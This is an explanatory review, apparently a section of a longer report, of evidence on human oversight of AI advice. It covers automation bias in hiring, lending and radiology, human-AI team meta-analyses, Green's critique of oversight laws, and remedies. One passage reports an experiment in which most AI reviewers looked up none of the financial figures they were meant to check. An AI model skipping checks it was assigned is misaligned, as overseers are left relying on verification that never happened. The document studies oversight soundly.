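Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested human oversight of biased AI advice in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, who did as many sums as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay after it had tripled in value. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models used neither.

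In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's grades. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose did more sums or repaid more. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

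The warning made no detectable difference. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one and rated it no less fair or accurate. Even when the AI's grades differed most, they picked the applicant it graded higher only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The AI's advice still changed whom participants chose. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that participants deciding alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic one, which also led participants to choose fewer Italians. The fair AI did not remove German participants' existing bias against Italians.

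These reviewers overrode the AI very often, so they were not simply accepting its advice. But they did not selectively override it when it was wrong, and they gained almost nothing from having it.

| Average result | Deciding alone | With the generic AI | If they had followed the generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid per 100 lent | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums completed | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

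The last column probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the researchers had no separate test data and the applicants in the pairs were the people whose results had been used to train the models. The task was also unfamiliar, and participants never learned how their choices turned out. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them asked for such feedback and for clearer guidance on when to override. Participants also tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, which suggests that a reviewer may not override a discriminatory recommendation if it seems to suit the company.

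### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in May 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
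|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These rates imply that the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. The very experienced radiologists caught many of the wrong suggestions but rejected nearly as many correct ones.

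*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of the bias but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Radiologists would also probably soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

A later eye-tracking study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham used a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. They also looked slightly less intensively at the images of these cancers when using the tool.

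The same readers were better at clearing healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious when they used the tool. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases with AI and 21% without it. A false alarm shows readers where to look, so they can examine the spot and dismiss it. They get no such notice when the AI misses a cancer, just as a driver gets none when a car does not report a sensor failure. The test included only 14 cancers that the AI missed and far more disease than ordinary screening, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

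Experience seems to protect readers better against an AI's false alarms than against its omissions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

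### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

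People working with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose between set options, as most reviewers do. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination beat the better of the two by 0.19, though that gain could be due to chance.

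The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Two tasks from one set of experiments, with the same design and equally accurate AI systems, show this difference.

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
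|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The participants were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

Organisations often buy a system because it is more accurate than their staff, and oversight laws then require those staff to correct it. Staff may still do this well if they know something the system doesn't, such as what a candidate said on the phone. Experiments that give reviewers and the system the same information exclude this advantage.

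### What newer AI changes

The experiments in that analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) did a similar analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure shows that the problem persists with more capable AI, but not that it has grown, because the figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results and its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 figure.

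Better AI may make a reviewer's task harder. In the older studies, reviewers tended to make results worse on decisions where the AI alone outperformed people, as it clearly did in the newer studies. Better AI also makes fewer errors, so reviewers find it harder to stay alert for them, just as drivers do with better driver assistance.

One response is to have another AI do the checking, but it may skip checks to save effort too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers checked financial figures in AI-written drafts and could look up each one in the company's accounts. When drafts had a 2% error rate, about three-quarters of the reviewers looked up nothing. That may be a sensible use of time when errors do little harm, but it means that adding an AI reviewer does not guarantee that the work is checked.

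Newer systems can also help reviewers by showing where an answer comes from. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing debt cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded. The tool cited passages in the case documents. With it, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and they needed over 25% less time. They also made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt. They could check a cited figure in seconds, which is much easier than judging whether a risk score of 7 should have been a 5.

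Researchers know less about oversight of AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) states that most research on AI oversight is either theoretical or based on artificial checking tasks. Yet many organisations already depend on human oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

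### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that staff must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Drawing on the earlier evidence, he argues that all three approaches fail because people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them.

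His examples include both kinds of error. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more people in jail. They were also frequently harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

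Green also argues that these policies cause harm, because a government that doubts an algorithm's accuracy can adopt it anyway by promising that a person will check it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame that person. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds that those who chose to buy and use such a system were more responsible than the detective.

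One proposal would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it; having a reviewer in place would not be enough. The agency would start with laboratory tests on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, then test the staff who would do the job and plan how to monitor them afterwards. It would publish its case, which the public or an elected body would have to approve.

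### Replies to Green

Green's critics and defenders may be comparing human oversight with different things. Human reviewers perform poorly compared with an accurate AI working alone. But if the law requires a person to decide anyway, the relevant comparison is with people who have no AI, and people usually decide better with AI than without it. Green would accept a tool that had been shown to improve human decisions. Until then, his default is to use no algorithm, which could delay a useful one while an agency tests it.

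*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats oversight as one safeguard among several. On that view, a reviewer who misses half the errors is still worth having, provided they do not introduce more. This works only if the other safeguards remain strong, but the EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its mistakes.

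Others value human involvement for reasons besides accuracy. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, considers human judgement essential in ambiguous credit cases. This view and Fink's advice to have people listen to those affected both support letting loan officers talk to applicants, but they do little to justify a reviewer who sees only scores.

The claim about blame also needs some qualification, since Article 14 of the EU AI Act places no duty on the individual reviewer. But the Act doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the reviewer, as the Detroit police force did.

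Green's proposal is more convincing than his general pessimism. He acknowledges one evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Some people can therefore do the task, and it is reasonable to ask an agency for evidence that its own staff can too. Laboratory tests may not predict how staff behave after two years in the job, so the monitoring he wants matters as much as the initial approval. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works.

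### Settings where oversight works

Despite the experiments on radiologists, breast screening provides the best evidence that people and AI can work well together. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. It did not produce significantly more false alarms, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

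These results concern the whole screening process, so they don't show how often a radiologist corrected the AI. The radiologists may have been as prone to automation bias as those in the experiments. But the AI was accurate and directed their attention to the women most likely to have cancer, so screening could improve even if radiologists sometimes followed its mistakes. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies question whether people and AI reliably catch each other's errors, and the trial does not contradict this.

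The working conditions were also favourable. Screening radiologists have years of training and full authority over whether to recall a patient. They can learn from further tests whether a suspicious image showed cancer, and the AI reduced their caseload.

Staff in public offices have often had none of these advantages. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. According to EDPS, advisers could formally change the category, but they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and their managers sometimes prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reviewers have real authority only if the time they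 spend overriding the system does not harm their careers.

Comparing such different settings cannot show how much each condition contributes. An adviser with half the workload might still have followed the algorithm if a manager objected to changes. But it is fairly clear that a reviewer without the time or permission to disagree cannot correct much, however well trained.

### Explanations and warnings

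Explanations are among the most popular remedies, but the evidence for them is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people improved more with generative AI when it gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the studies with explanations may differ in other ways.

Some explanations make reviewers less accurate. EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of an AI. Their choices became less accurate when the AI gave a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation. A plausible reason can make a wrong answer more convincing. The court tool's citations probably worked better because they led reviewers to independent evidence instead of more of the AI's reasoning.

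Warning people about an AI's flaws seems to do little to stop them from following its errors. The Joint Research Centre's participants knew that their AI could lead them to discriminate and followed it anyway. A 2026 review for sonographers, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, describes clinicians who followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from showing the AI's confidence and did not assess accountability.

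### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions, and considers it promising but in need of further testing.

Judging by the eye-tracking study, a first reading without AI could prevent a drop of up to 32 percentage points in the detection rate for cancers that the AI missed, if readers stuck to what they had found. They would also have to accept the AI's help with healthy cases, where their unaided judgement was worse. The extra reading takes time, so the method suits a few serious decisions better than hundreds of routine ones.

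Dividing a task between people and AI is an alternative that adds less work. In the 2026 update, human-AI combinations did better when the two handled different parts of the task. The older analysis included only three such experiments, and their small average gain could be due to chance.

Dividing cases between the system and human reviewers works only if the system refers the right cases to the reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases but only 29.6% of the other's.

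### Planted errors and override rates

Testers can measure oversight by planting errors, as *EduPanel* did and as AESIA's "forced error" mode does. There is less evidence that planting errors improves reviewers' performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong, but Green cites research showing that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Dratsch and colleagues did roughly the opposite, starting with ten correct suggestions. Repeating their experiment with several obvious mistakes at the start would show how much seeing errors early helps.

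Override rates are hard to interpret whether they are low, as in the recruitment example, or high. In the example at the start of this section, the reviewer overrode 134 of 1,000 decisions. Only 44 of those overrides, about a third, were right, although the 13.4% override rate might look like healthy independence.

The override rate becomes useful when someone checks samples of both overrides and accepted outputs against what later turned out to be correct. Green also wants agencies to look for racial disparities in overrides, which an overall rate would not show. Logs are better than surveys for this purpose, because the Joint Research Centre's participants had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

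Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green lists this requirement among the measures that still need evaluation. It might prevent careless overrides, such as when judges detained people the algorithm recommended releasing. But it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, which gives a tired reviewer another reason to accept a wrong answer. Asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances as well would make the effort more equal.
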